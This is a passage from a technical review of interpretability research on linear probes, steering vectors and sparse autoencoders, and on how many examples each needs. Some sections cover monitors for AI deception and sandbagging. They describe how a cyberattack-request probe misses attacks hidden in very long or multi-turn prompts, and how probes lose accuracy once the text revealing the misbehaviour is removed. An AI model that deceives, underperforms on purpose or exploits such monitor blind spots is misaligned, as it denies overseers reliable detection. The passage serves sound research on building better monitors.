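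Changing the dataset caused a similar problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on the 1,000 examples in MASK and applied them to DolusChat. At the threshold that caught 90% of lies, the detectors for Qwen models flagged over 30% of truthful answers. Detectors trained on DolusChat flagged under 3% in all but the smallest models. The MASK-trained detectors for Llama did better than those for Qwen, but still worse than detectors trained on DolusChat.

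*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a monitor for requests to help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. An attention probe trained without long prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, which could run to about a million tokens. When the training data included long prompts, the probe missed 1.3% of the attacks in very long prompts.

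Training on those long prompts took 22 times as much compute. A different probe design, which needs less, averages scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so that harmless code doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage. Trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 3% of the long attacks. But it missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, for which it had only 41 training examples. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation takes varied training data as well as a good design.

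### How reliable is a handful?

"Reliable" in the title of Tyagi and Heimersheim's paper refers only to classification. In the worked example, 5 positives and 1,750 negatives give an AUROC of 0.87, but the direction is 58 degrees from the true one, which is too far to support a claim about how the model represents spam.

The spam test was also easy. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe can find what the model knows, so they kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted with a few examples. The same prompt would therefore have sorted every email they kept correctly without a probe. They acknowledge that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on complex misbehaviour, and that they probed only one layer of each model. With three positives, a researcher would have little basis for choosing a layer for a new concept.

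Probes do worse on harder tests. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that AUROC for detecting bias, flattery of the user and deliberate underperformance fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed the text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or written reasoning. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, the best probe for predicting a model's later misbehaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. For five of the six pairs of domains tested, training on one domain gave no improvement in the other.

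Half the examples in the spam and honesty test sets were positive, a much larger share than a monitor would see in real traffic. This share doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect what fraction of a probe's alarms are correct. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then out of 100,000 conversations the probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and 999 of the others, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. That is acceptable if a second model that needs more compute checks each alarm, as McKenzie and colleagues propose.

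A researcher with only a handful of positives also can't measure a probe's catch rate precisely. Tyagi and Heimersheim could, because they had plenty of spam and only simulated a shortage. If a probe catches all three positives set aside for testing, its true catch rate could still be as low as 37%, since a probe with that rate would catch all three about one time in 20.

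## Resampling studies: whether the direction itself settles

A probe can classify well before its direction settles, so a flat learning curve doesn't show that another sample would give the same vector. Researchers can test this directly by resampling, which means computing the direction many times from different sets of examples and measuring the cosines between the results.

### How many pairs steady a steering vector

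*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, applies this test to 36 datasets. Each covers one behaviour, such as preferring $10 now to $100 next week. The two texts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the final answer, which is a letter, "Yes" or "No". Braun recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation at that answer token in layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and took the difference in means.

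For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 of each size, and measured the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.90 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs give a stable direction for most of these behaviours, and he used 250 pairs in the other experiments.

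The cosines are somewhat flattering, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of 150 pairs makes up 30% of the reference, so the two share some of their noise. The thesis doesn't correct for this, but the earlier noise formula can be extended to do so. If r is again the noise variance relative to the squared length of the signal, the expected cosine between a subset of n pairs and the reference is

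√( (1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n) )

The table compares this to the expected cosine with the true direction, which is the direction that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. All the values are calculated for r = 25, not measured.

| Pairs | Cosine with the 500-pair reference | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
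| 250 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The correction is small for a typical dataset, but it changes the number of pairs needed. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction takes 231 pairs instead of 150, so Braun's choice of 250 was sensible. The correction is much larger for noisy behaviours. With r = 500, a subset of 250 pairs would have an expected cosine of 0.82 with the reference but only 0.58 with the true direction.

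Comparing the directions from two separate halves of the 500 pairs avoids the problem. For r = 25, the two directions should have a cosine of about 0.91 with each other, and each should have a cosine of about 0.95, the square root of 0.91, with the true direction.

### What fast settling shows

Judging by Braun's plotted curves, the directions for behaviours that were easier to steer also tended to settle sooner. Part of this follows from the noise formula, since r is small when the individual pairs point in similar directions. Braun also found a link with behaviour that the formula doesn't imply. When the individual pairs agreed more closely with the final vector, the steering effect was larger and fewer inputs moved the wrong way.

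A researcher can therefore estimate r with a pilot study of 20 pairs. The average cosine between the difference vectors of two separate pairs is about 1/(1 + r), and 20 pairs give 190 such cosines. An average of 0.038 implies an r of 25, and therefore that about 107 pairs are needed for a cosine of 0.90. The estimate is rough, but it needs few pairs and gives some early indication of whether a behaviour will be hard to steer.

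The number of pairs needed also depends heavily on the type of prompt. Braun compared seven types, some of which put an instruction before the question to encourage the behaviour in the positives and discourage it in the negatives. When the prompts had such an instruction and no answer at the end, most datasets passed 0.95 with ten pairs. By the same formula, r must then be about 1 or less.

The vectors that settled quickly did not steer better. All seven prompt types had similar effects on average, and none was clearly best, even though their vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.86. The behaviours that were easy to steer were mostly the same across prompt types, but the individual inputs that responded varied much more.

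According to Braun, the cosines are low partly because choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations. The instructions may also explain the fast settling. If their wording barely changes from pair to pair, its peculiarities don't average out, and the resampling test counts them as signal. "Ten pairs are enough" and "150 pairs are enough" can both be true of the same behaviour because they refer to different vectors.

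### Steady methods and accurate ones

All of Braun's vectors are differences in means. Gao and colleagues compared the stability of several methods, and their accuracy on six models and six datasets. Their own method is the logistic probe with a tuned penalty described earlier. The others are a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, the difference in means, a method called GCS that represents a concept as a distribution over directions, and a nonlinear method called xRFM that also yields a direction.

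Gao and colleagues tested stability on three of the models. At each layer, they dropped a random 20% of the training and validation examples, recomputed the direction, and repeated this 20 times. A layer's stability is the average absolute cosine between the 20 directions. In the table, accuracy is the average over all 36 combinations of model and dataset, at the layer that did best in validation. Stability is averaged over layers, and the table shows the median of those averages across 18 combinations.

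| Method | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| GCS | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic probe, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Logistic probe, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| xRFM | 86.4% | 0.70 |

The methods that rely on averaging were the steadiest, and the tuned logistic probe was the most accurate. Tuning the penalty improved both accuracy and stability over the fixed penalty. (The figure for xRFM isn't strictly comparable, because Gao and colleagues measured its directions in rescaled coordinates.)

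The gain in accuracy depended on the concept. For statements about cities, every method reached nearly 98% accuracy or higher on every model. For hate speech, the tuned probe beat the difference in means by 5 to 8 points.

Like Braun's cosines, the stability scores are inflated because any two runs share about 80% of their examples. With that much overlap, two differences in means would have a cosine of about 0.80 even if the activations contained no trace of the concept, so 0.80 is roughly the lowest score to expect from this method. By the noise formula, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between two samples of the same size with no shared examples, which is still very good.

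It isn't clear how bad a score of 0.81 is for fitted probes, because the score expected by chance is unknown. Refitting each probe on shuffled labels would provide that baseline, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a control.

Two methods can both be stable and still differ in accuracy. For sarcastic headlines on the smallest Qwen model, the difference in means had a stability of 0.99 and the tuned probe 0.98, but their accuracies were 82.7% and 90.9%. The threshold may account for some of this gap, since Gao and colleagues didn't tune it for the difference in means and instead set it midway between the two averages. The rest would have to come from differences between the directions.

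### When methods settle on different vectors

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart such directions can be. They gave models contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, requires an answer in JSON (a structured data format), while the user asks for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. The probes use the last token of the prompt to predict which side the model will follow.

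| Method | Direction | Best balanced accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ | 0.81 | 14 |
| Covariance-adjusted difference | Σ⁻¹δ | 0.97 | 26 |
| Logistic probe | fitted weights | 0.92 | 20 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference in means and the covariance-adjusted direction, 0.07 between the difference in means and the logistic probe, and 0.30 between the covariance-adjusted direction and the logistic probe. A cosine of 0.02 is barely above chance in 4,096 dimensions, so the difference in means was almost unrelated to the covariance-adjusted direction.

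A control experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggests that their probes differ in accuracy, although they describe them as equally accurate. A classifier that saw no activations, only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side gave it, reached 0.80. The difference in means scored barely higher, so this direction may only be distinguishing conflicts where the model usually follows the system prompt from those where it usually doesn't. The covariance-adjusted direction reached 0.97, so it clearly contains more information than that.

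Noise could also explain some of the disagreement. Suppose that two methods would give directions with a cosine of 0.5 if they had unlimited data, and that each method's actual estimate has a cosine of 0.6 with its unlimited-data direction. If the errors are independent, the measured cosine between the two estimates will be about 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.18. The covariance-adjusted direction is especially sensitive to noise because Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only a tiny constant to Σ before inverting it. They don't report how similar each method's directions are across fresh samples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

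But the methods can also disagree with no noise at all. Take a model with two dimensions, horizontal and vertical. The class averages differ by 10 units horizontally and 1 unit vertically. Within each class, the horizontal coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the vertical one of 0.5, and the two vary independently. Then

δ = (10, 1)

Σ⁻¹δ = (10/100, 1/0.25) = (0.1, 4)

The difference in means, δ, is almost horizontal because the class averages are furthest apart along that axis. The adjusted direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is almost vertical because the vertical difference, though small, is twice the vertical spread within a class. The angle between the two directions is 83 degrees (a cosine of 0.12). If the activations are Gaussian, the AUROC is 0.76 along δ and 0.94 along Σ⁻¹δ. Neither direction has any sampling error, so more examples wouldn't bring them closer together.

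The example also shows why a good classifier can be poor at steering. Turning an average negative into an average positive requires adding (10, 1). If we instead move along the adjusted direction until the probe's score has risen by the full gap between the classes, we add only about (0.03, 1.25). The probe now gives the score of an average positive, but the horizontal coordinate has hardly changed. If later layers read the concept from that coordinate, the model will behave almost as before.

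### The best direction for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions between the two extremes,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

This is equivalent to discriminant analysis with shrinkage, and a larger λ moves the direction towards the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both as a probe and for steering. To keep the comparison fair, they chose steering strengths at which every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

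Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means. The best λ was larger for steering than for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

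How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text to find the direction and to steer.

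In the earlier shrinkage formula, the best probes put half the weight on the estimated covariance, and the best steering directions put at most about 9% on it. This should help researchers who have too few examples to estimate the covariance well. But Sadeghi and Becker kept the number of examples fixed, so they don't show how the best λ changes when data are scarce.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar split when they steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their conflicts. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its intelligible answers. The covariance-adjusted direction separated the two outcomes best at the layer they steered, but adding it raised the figure only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic directions, one fitted to each conflict, raised the figure to 53.0%.

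At a strength where the average of the four directions reached 39.5%, the individual directions reached only 11% to 26%. This may be because each direction combines a part common to all the conflicts with a part specific to its own conflict. If the specific part has three times the squared length of the common part, a single direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the common part, and the average of four has a cosine of 0.76. If so, adding new kinds of conflict would improve the direction more than adding examples of the same kind.

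This can't be the whole explanation, because a single logistic probe fitted to all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average and still steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the worse steering to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which dominated the probe. They didn't steer with the plain difference in means, so we don't know whether it would have steered as well as the average.

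Stability doesn't predict how well a direction steers either. Gao and colleagues steered film-review text with their tuned probe and with GCS, the more stable of the two. On a ten-point scale, a language-model judge rated the intended sentiment at an average of 2.9 with the tuned probe, 2.1 with GCS and 1.7 without steering. These averages cover the 160 of 300 cases in which every output was valid.

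### What more pairs do for steering

Few studies vary the number of examples and measure steering directly. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did so with Llama 3.1 8B as part of a study of 50 behaviours. They report that about ten examples are enough to capture a direction, while 100 or more allow stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent. With small datasets, the behaviour was most pronounced at low steering strengths and faded as the strength rose, but it kept growing with larger datasets.

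The noise formula explains why this should happen. For every unit that a vector pushes along the concept, it also pushes √(r/n) units in random directions. With r = 25, that is 1.6 units for a vector built from ten pairs and 0.5 for one built from 100. At low strength the random push may do little damage to the text, but as the strength rises, the noisier vector disrupts the text first.

The evidence is thin, however. Bas and Novak show only one curve, for a vegan persona, and give no table of results by sample size. Their standard dataset for each behaviour also combined just ten prompts with 20 questions, so extra examples of this kind average out quirks of the questions but not of the prompts.

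They also found that the distance between the average positive and the average negative did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.05 across the 50 behaviours). Braun did find a relationship after dividing the distance by the spread within each class. The two results are compatible, because a large distance is weak evidence of a good direction when the spread is also large.

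Using more pairs doesn't fix every failure. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were among the first to check how steering affects individual inputs, not just the average. They tested 40 datasets on two models and used 40% of each dataset, about 400 examples in most cases, to compute the vector. On several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Braun later found that it did so for about a third of all inputs, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

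Tan and colleagues suggested that small or poor datasets might be one reason vectors fail on some inputs. Braun's convergence curves, which come from the same collection of datasets, make a shortage of pairs a less likely cause. With 400 pairs, even the vector for a behaviour four times as noisy as the typical one would have an expected cosine of 0.89 with its true direction. For many of these behaviours, the vector has probably settled but doesn't work on every input.

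Part of the problem comes from the question format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was A or B, and whether it was "Yes" or "No", so the vectors shouldn't be biased towards a particular letter or word. Even so, some behaviours were easier to steer when the answer was A and others when it was B. More balancing can't remove this effect, because the training data were already balanced.

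A concept can also seem impossible to steer because the researcher took activations from the wrong token. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts on Llama-3.1-8B, including fears, moods and academic specialities. For each concept they used 400 statements, half of them preceded by an instruction, such as to imitate someone afraid of marriage. They kept the data and method fixed and changed only which of the prompt's last four tokens they took activations from.

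Those four tokens form the header that introduces the model's reply, and they are the same in every prompt. With activations from the marker that opens the header, 74.5% of the fears could be steered, compared with only 9.3% with activations from the next token, the word "assistant". For moods, the marker that closes the header worked better than the opening marker (99.0% compared with 72.5%), so no single token was best for everything. Other ways of finding the direction, including the difference in means, showed similar differences between tokens.

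Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose the token separately at each layer, taking the one that attended most to the instruction. This raised the average across the five classes of concept to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the token used in earlier work. When they also changed the labels and the choice of layers, they could steer about 95% of the concepts. They conclude that hundreds of concepts can look unsteerable only because of the choice of tokens and layers. If a direction is stable but has no effect, it therefore makes sense to try other tokens and layers before collecting more examples.

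## Data budgets for methods that learn from unlabelled text

Every direction so far came either from labelled examples or from an SAE that someone had already trained. Training an SAE requires no labels, but it does require a lot of text. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that each SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and that the whole collection took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A researcher whose model has no published SAE needs to know how much of that text is necessary.

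### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE processes each activation x in four steps:

1. The encoder, a matrix W with offsets b, computes a score for every latent: Wx + b.
2. A sparsity rule turns most of the scores into zeros. The remaining ones are the strengths f₁, f₂, …, f_F.
3. The decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to their strengths, plus the constant c, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
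4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions slightly to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional model has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.6, 0.8), the sum of the first and the third. If the encoder's scores are 1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the sparsity rule keeps the two largest, the reconstruction is (1.54, 0.72), with a squared error of 0.01. Training then adjusts the scores and the directions to reduce this error.

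SAE types differ mainly in the sparsity rule. A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and uses the penalty α to keep the positive scores few and small. A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k highest scores for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token over a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group learns to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

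A large dictionary needs many tokens partly because it has many weights to train. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million weights. Most tokens also contribute very little to training any given latent. With 80 latents active per token, the average latent is active on one token in 205, or about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens. In a dictionary of a million latents, it would be active only 400 times.

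Rare concepts are harder still, because a concept that occurs once in a million tokens occurs only 5 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 500 times in 500 million. Even if the SAE averaged exactly the right tokens, the earlier noise formula with r = 25 gives an expected cosine with the true direction of 0.41 for 5 occurrences and 0.98 for 500.

Concepts also have to appear separately in the text. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Representing the pair with one latent is more efficient than using two. A larger and more varied collection of text is more likely to contain one concept without the other.

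### Training on 1% of the activations

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data directly in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The reference SAEs used 500 million activations from web text. The smaller runs kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations (5, 25 or 50 million) from the same kind of stream.

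The table gives three scores for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, 80 of them active per token.

| Activations | Loss recovered | Probing with one latent | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.732 | 0.815 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.729 | 0.835 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.765 | 0.821 |

Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as with the real activation, and 0 means it predicts as badly as with an activation of all zeros. The second score is the accuracy of the latent that best separates examples of a labelled concept from other examples. The third score measures how well a language model's description of each latent, based on texts that activate it, predicts the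 latent's activity on other texts.

Reconstruction comes close to the reference with little data, but the scale makes the smallest run look better than it is. Zeroing a layer is so damaging that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores near 1. The reference falls 0.013 short of a perfect score and the 5-million SAE falls 0.021 short, so the 5-million SAE does about 60% more damage.

The probing scores are noisy, as the drop between 25 and 50 million shows. Averaged over 12 ReLU settings on Gemma-2-2B, the reference scored 0.018 higher than the 5-million runs and 0.004 higher than the 50-million runs, and the second gap could easily be chance. For BatchTopK, the smaller runs did slightly better on average, but four settings are too few to rule out a real difference of a few points.

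More data made one fault, absorption, worse. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as one for "starts with the letter L", fails to activate on the word "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" activates instead. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, the ReLU reference SAEs scored 0.098 lower than the 5-million SAEs. In four other tests, which edit latents to change or remove information, scores mostly rose and fell irregularly as the amount of data increased.

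Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a well-chosen 1% would work better than a random 1%. They used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected and so favours unusual activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the 5 million activations it selected were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream, while random selection left the average length unchanged. Farthest-point sampling made reconstruction worse, but the latents' descriptions were more accurate in 79% of the matched comparisons.

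The better descriptions may come more from sparsity than from diversity. In one BatchTopK setting with 65,536 latents and 5 million activations, farthest-point sampling raised the description score from 0.785 to 0.848, but it also lowered the number of active latents per token from 80 to 53. Sparser SAEs tend to get better descriptions anyway. Among the ReLU references with 16,384 latents, the score was 0.71 with about 1,290 active latents and 0.85 with 84. A fair test of diversity would compare SAEs with the same number of active latents.

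### Similar behaviour from different latents

Two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well and still contain different directions. To compare the directions, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small run with one in the reference. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees.

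| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Even with 50 million activations, when reconstruction is nearly as good as the reference's, more than half of the latents have no close match in the reference. The dictionaries are still related, though. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the latents, and the average decoder cosine was 0.45. The best match among thousands of random directions would have a cosine below 0.1.

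Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the latents should agree. Take one SAE trained on all the data and another trained on a fixed random share of it. As the total amount of data grows without limit, their directions become identical, apart from the order of the latents, under four conditions:

1. Both runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of activations.
2. With enough data, each run's average loss approaches the loss over the whole distribution of text.
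3. Training finds a dictionary that is nearly the best one for its data.
4. Only one dictionary is the best, apart from the order of its latents.

The first two conditions give both runs nearly the same loss to minimise. The third brings both close to a minimum, and the fourth ensures that it is the same minimum. The argument fails at its first step for farthest-point sampling, which changes the mix of activations.

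The theorem gives no sample size, so it doesn't show whether 50 million activations should be enough. It is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. More data helps with the second condition, but it can't make the best dictionary unique or guarantee that training will find it.

### How much the small runs save

These runs used only 5 million activations but still took considerable compute, because the language model had to process all 500 million tokens to keep a random 1% of the activations. The result therefore doesn't apply to someone who has only 5 million tokens of text. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, 5 million consecutive tokens fill about 4,900 contexts, whereas a random 1% of 500 million comes from about 490,000. Activations from the same passage share a topic and style, so the random sample is far more varied than the same number of consecutive tokens.

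The saving in training is doubtful too. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because at 2,048 activations per step, 500 million activations are enough for 244,000 steps and 5 million for only 2,400.

The sparsity figures suggest that the small-data runs still took many steps. The sparsity penalty in these SAEs builds up over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with about half the intended penalty. Among the 16,384-latent ReLU references, halving the strongest penalty raised the number of active latents from 84 to 271. The SAE trained on 5 million activations with the strongest penalty had 83 active latents, so it had probably trained well past the build-up. If so, the small runs used each activation about 100 times and took no fewer training steps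 than the larger runs.

Even if each activation were used only once in training, most of the computation would remain, because most of it goes into running the model. By the usual estimates, running Gemma-2-2B as far as layer 12 takes about four times as many operations per token as training a 16,384-latent SAE on the resulting activations.

The thinned sets clearly save storage. At two bytes per number, 500 million Gemma-2-2B activations take up 2.3 terabytes, while 5 million take up 23 gigabytes. A researcher could collect the smaller set once, keep it on a laptop and train many SAEs on it.

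### What two full-size runs share

Even two full-size runs don't agree completely, which makes the shared percentages less meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed, which determines the random initial weights. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents under the matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues took from this work. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

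A single reference SAE is therefore not a definitive list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, training with another seed might have produced one.

In the nearest comparison for Gemma-2-2B, *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs from different seeds on 100 million tokens of web text. They found that 42% of the latents matched, on a looser test that used only the decoder directions. The 29% that Ghosh and colleagues found for BatchTopK at 50 million tokens therefore seems less likely to be due to too little data, since much of the mismatch might remain with any amount of data.

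However, the 29% may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, so its latents may have nothing in common except their starting point. A small run with its own seed would probably share less with the reference than the table suggests. A second 500-million run from another seed would show how much of the disagreement is due to data.

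Training SAEs on more tokens makes their latents more reproducible across seeds, but the gains shrink. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small early language model, using a billion tokens and a different seed for each. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. As they raised the budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly.

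The choice of SAE type had a larger effect. In ReLU SAEs, 76% to 81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but these SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83% to 86%, against 89%). In Ghosh and colleagues' table, ReLU also has far more shared latents than BatchTopK at every budget. A researcher who has little data and cares about individual latents therefore has a good reason to use ReLU SAEs despite their poorer reconstruction.

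Unstable latents matter little individually. They were active less often than stable ones, and their descriptions tended to concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions.

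Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs cover much the same subspace. A synthetic test with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane, shows how this can happen. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many other sets of directions can replace those 20 and reconstruct the data about as well, so the set an SAE learns depends on the seed. The fourth condition of the theorem fails here, and training on more tokens can't fix that. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

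### Dictionaries without SAE training

If small SAEs are hard to reproduce anyway, a simpler method might give as much for less. Liu and Han's ICA Lens uses independent component analysis, a much older technique for separating mixed signals. It relies on the fact that a concept is usually absent from most tokens and strong in a few, so scores along its direction pile up near zero with some extreme values. Scores along a random direction mix many concepts and tend towards a bell curve. The method therefore looks for directions whose scores look least like one:

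1. Collect one million activations from random positions in a collection of documents, and rescale each to length 1.
2. Subtract the average, then stretch and rotate the space so that every direction has the same variance. This step is called whitening.
3. Search for the set of perpendicular directions in the whitened space whose scores are furthest from a bell curve.

One million activations is 4,000 times fewer than the smallest Gemma Scope budget. The language model has to process more text than that, but at most about 10 million tokens, because the collection has 10,000 documents and Liu and Han cut each to 1,024 tokens. The drawback is a small dictionary. There can be no more directions than dimensions, so the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has at most 2,304, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens will almost certainly not have its own direction.

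Liu and Han report that these directions are competitive with public SAEs at probing with a few latents. The directions did better than public SAEs in a test that removes a small or medium number of directions to disrupt one concept while leaving others alone. Liu and Han recommend the method for a first look at a model, before deciding where a full SAE is worthwhile.

The convergence figures don't show how much data the method needs. The algorithm converged in 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers with 1,000 activations, and in 10 with a million. But GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so with only 1,000 points many directions look unusual by chance, and the algorithm can converge on those as easily as on real concepts. Comparing the directions from two separate samples would be a better test of whether a sample is large enough.

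In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) used between 0.3 and 15 million tokens to build each dictionary. The method sorts activations into regions rather than splitting them into parts. It subtracts a common centre from each activation, rescales the result to length 1, and processes the activations in order. If an activation is close enough to an existing exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new region. The only major setting is the distance that counts as close, which determines the number of regions.

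One of them, with 5,796 regions from 3.6 million tokens, did well on AXBENCH's 500 concepts. The region for each concept was chosen with 144 labelled texts, as was the best SAE latent in the earlier comparison. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's chat version, the average AUROC was 0.937 for the regions, 0.911 for the best SAE latents and 0.946 for the difference in means. The Gemma Scope SAE was trained on about 1,100 times as many tokens as the regions.

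The score of 0.937 is impressive given how little the method requires, but counting words scored 0.931 on the same test, so detecting most of these concepts again required no access to the model. The 0.937 is also the best of five settings, the lowest of which scored 0.889.

The method is much weaker at reconstruction. A dictionary of 203 regions recovered 0.52 of the loss, while Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million SAE recovered 0.98 at the same layer. Much of this gap is by design, since each token belongs to just one region and the dictionary is tiny. The method also misses concepts that are always weaker than their neighbours, which Rumbelow illustrates with colour words. A coarse dictionary might have one region per colour, and a finer one would split each colour by language, but no dictionary would have a region for language alone.

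The regions also depend on the order of the text. A single run is enough to predict roughly which regions would reappear in another order. The score is

D = log₁₀(number of members × coherence²)

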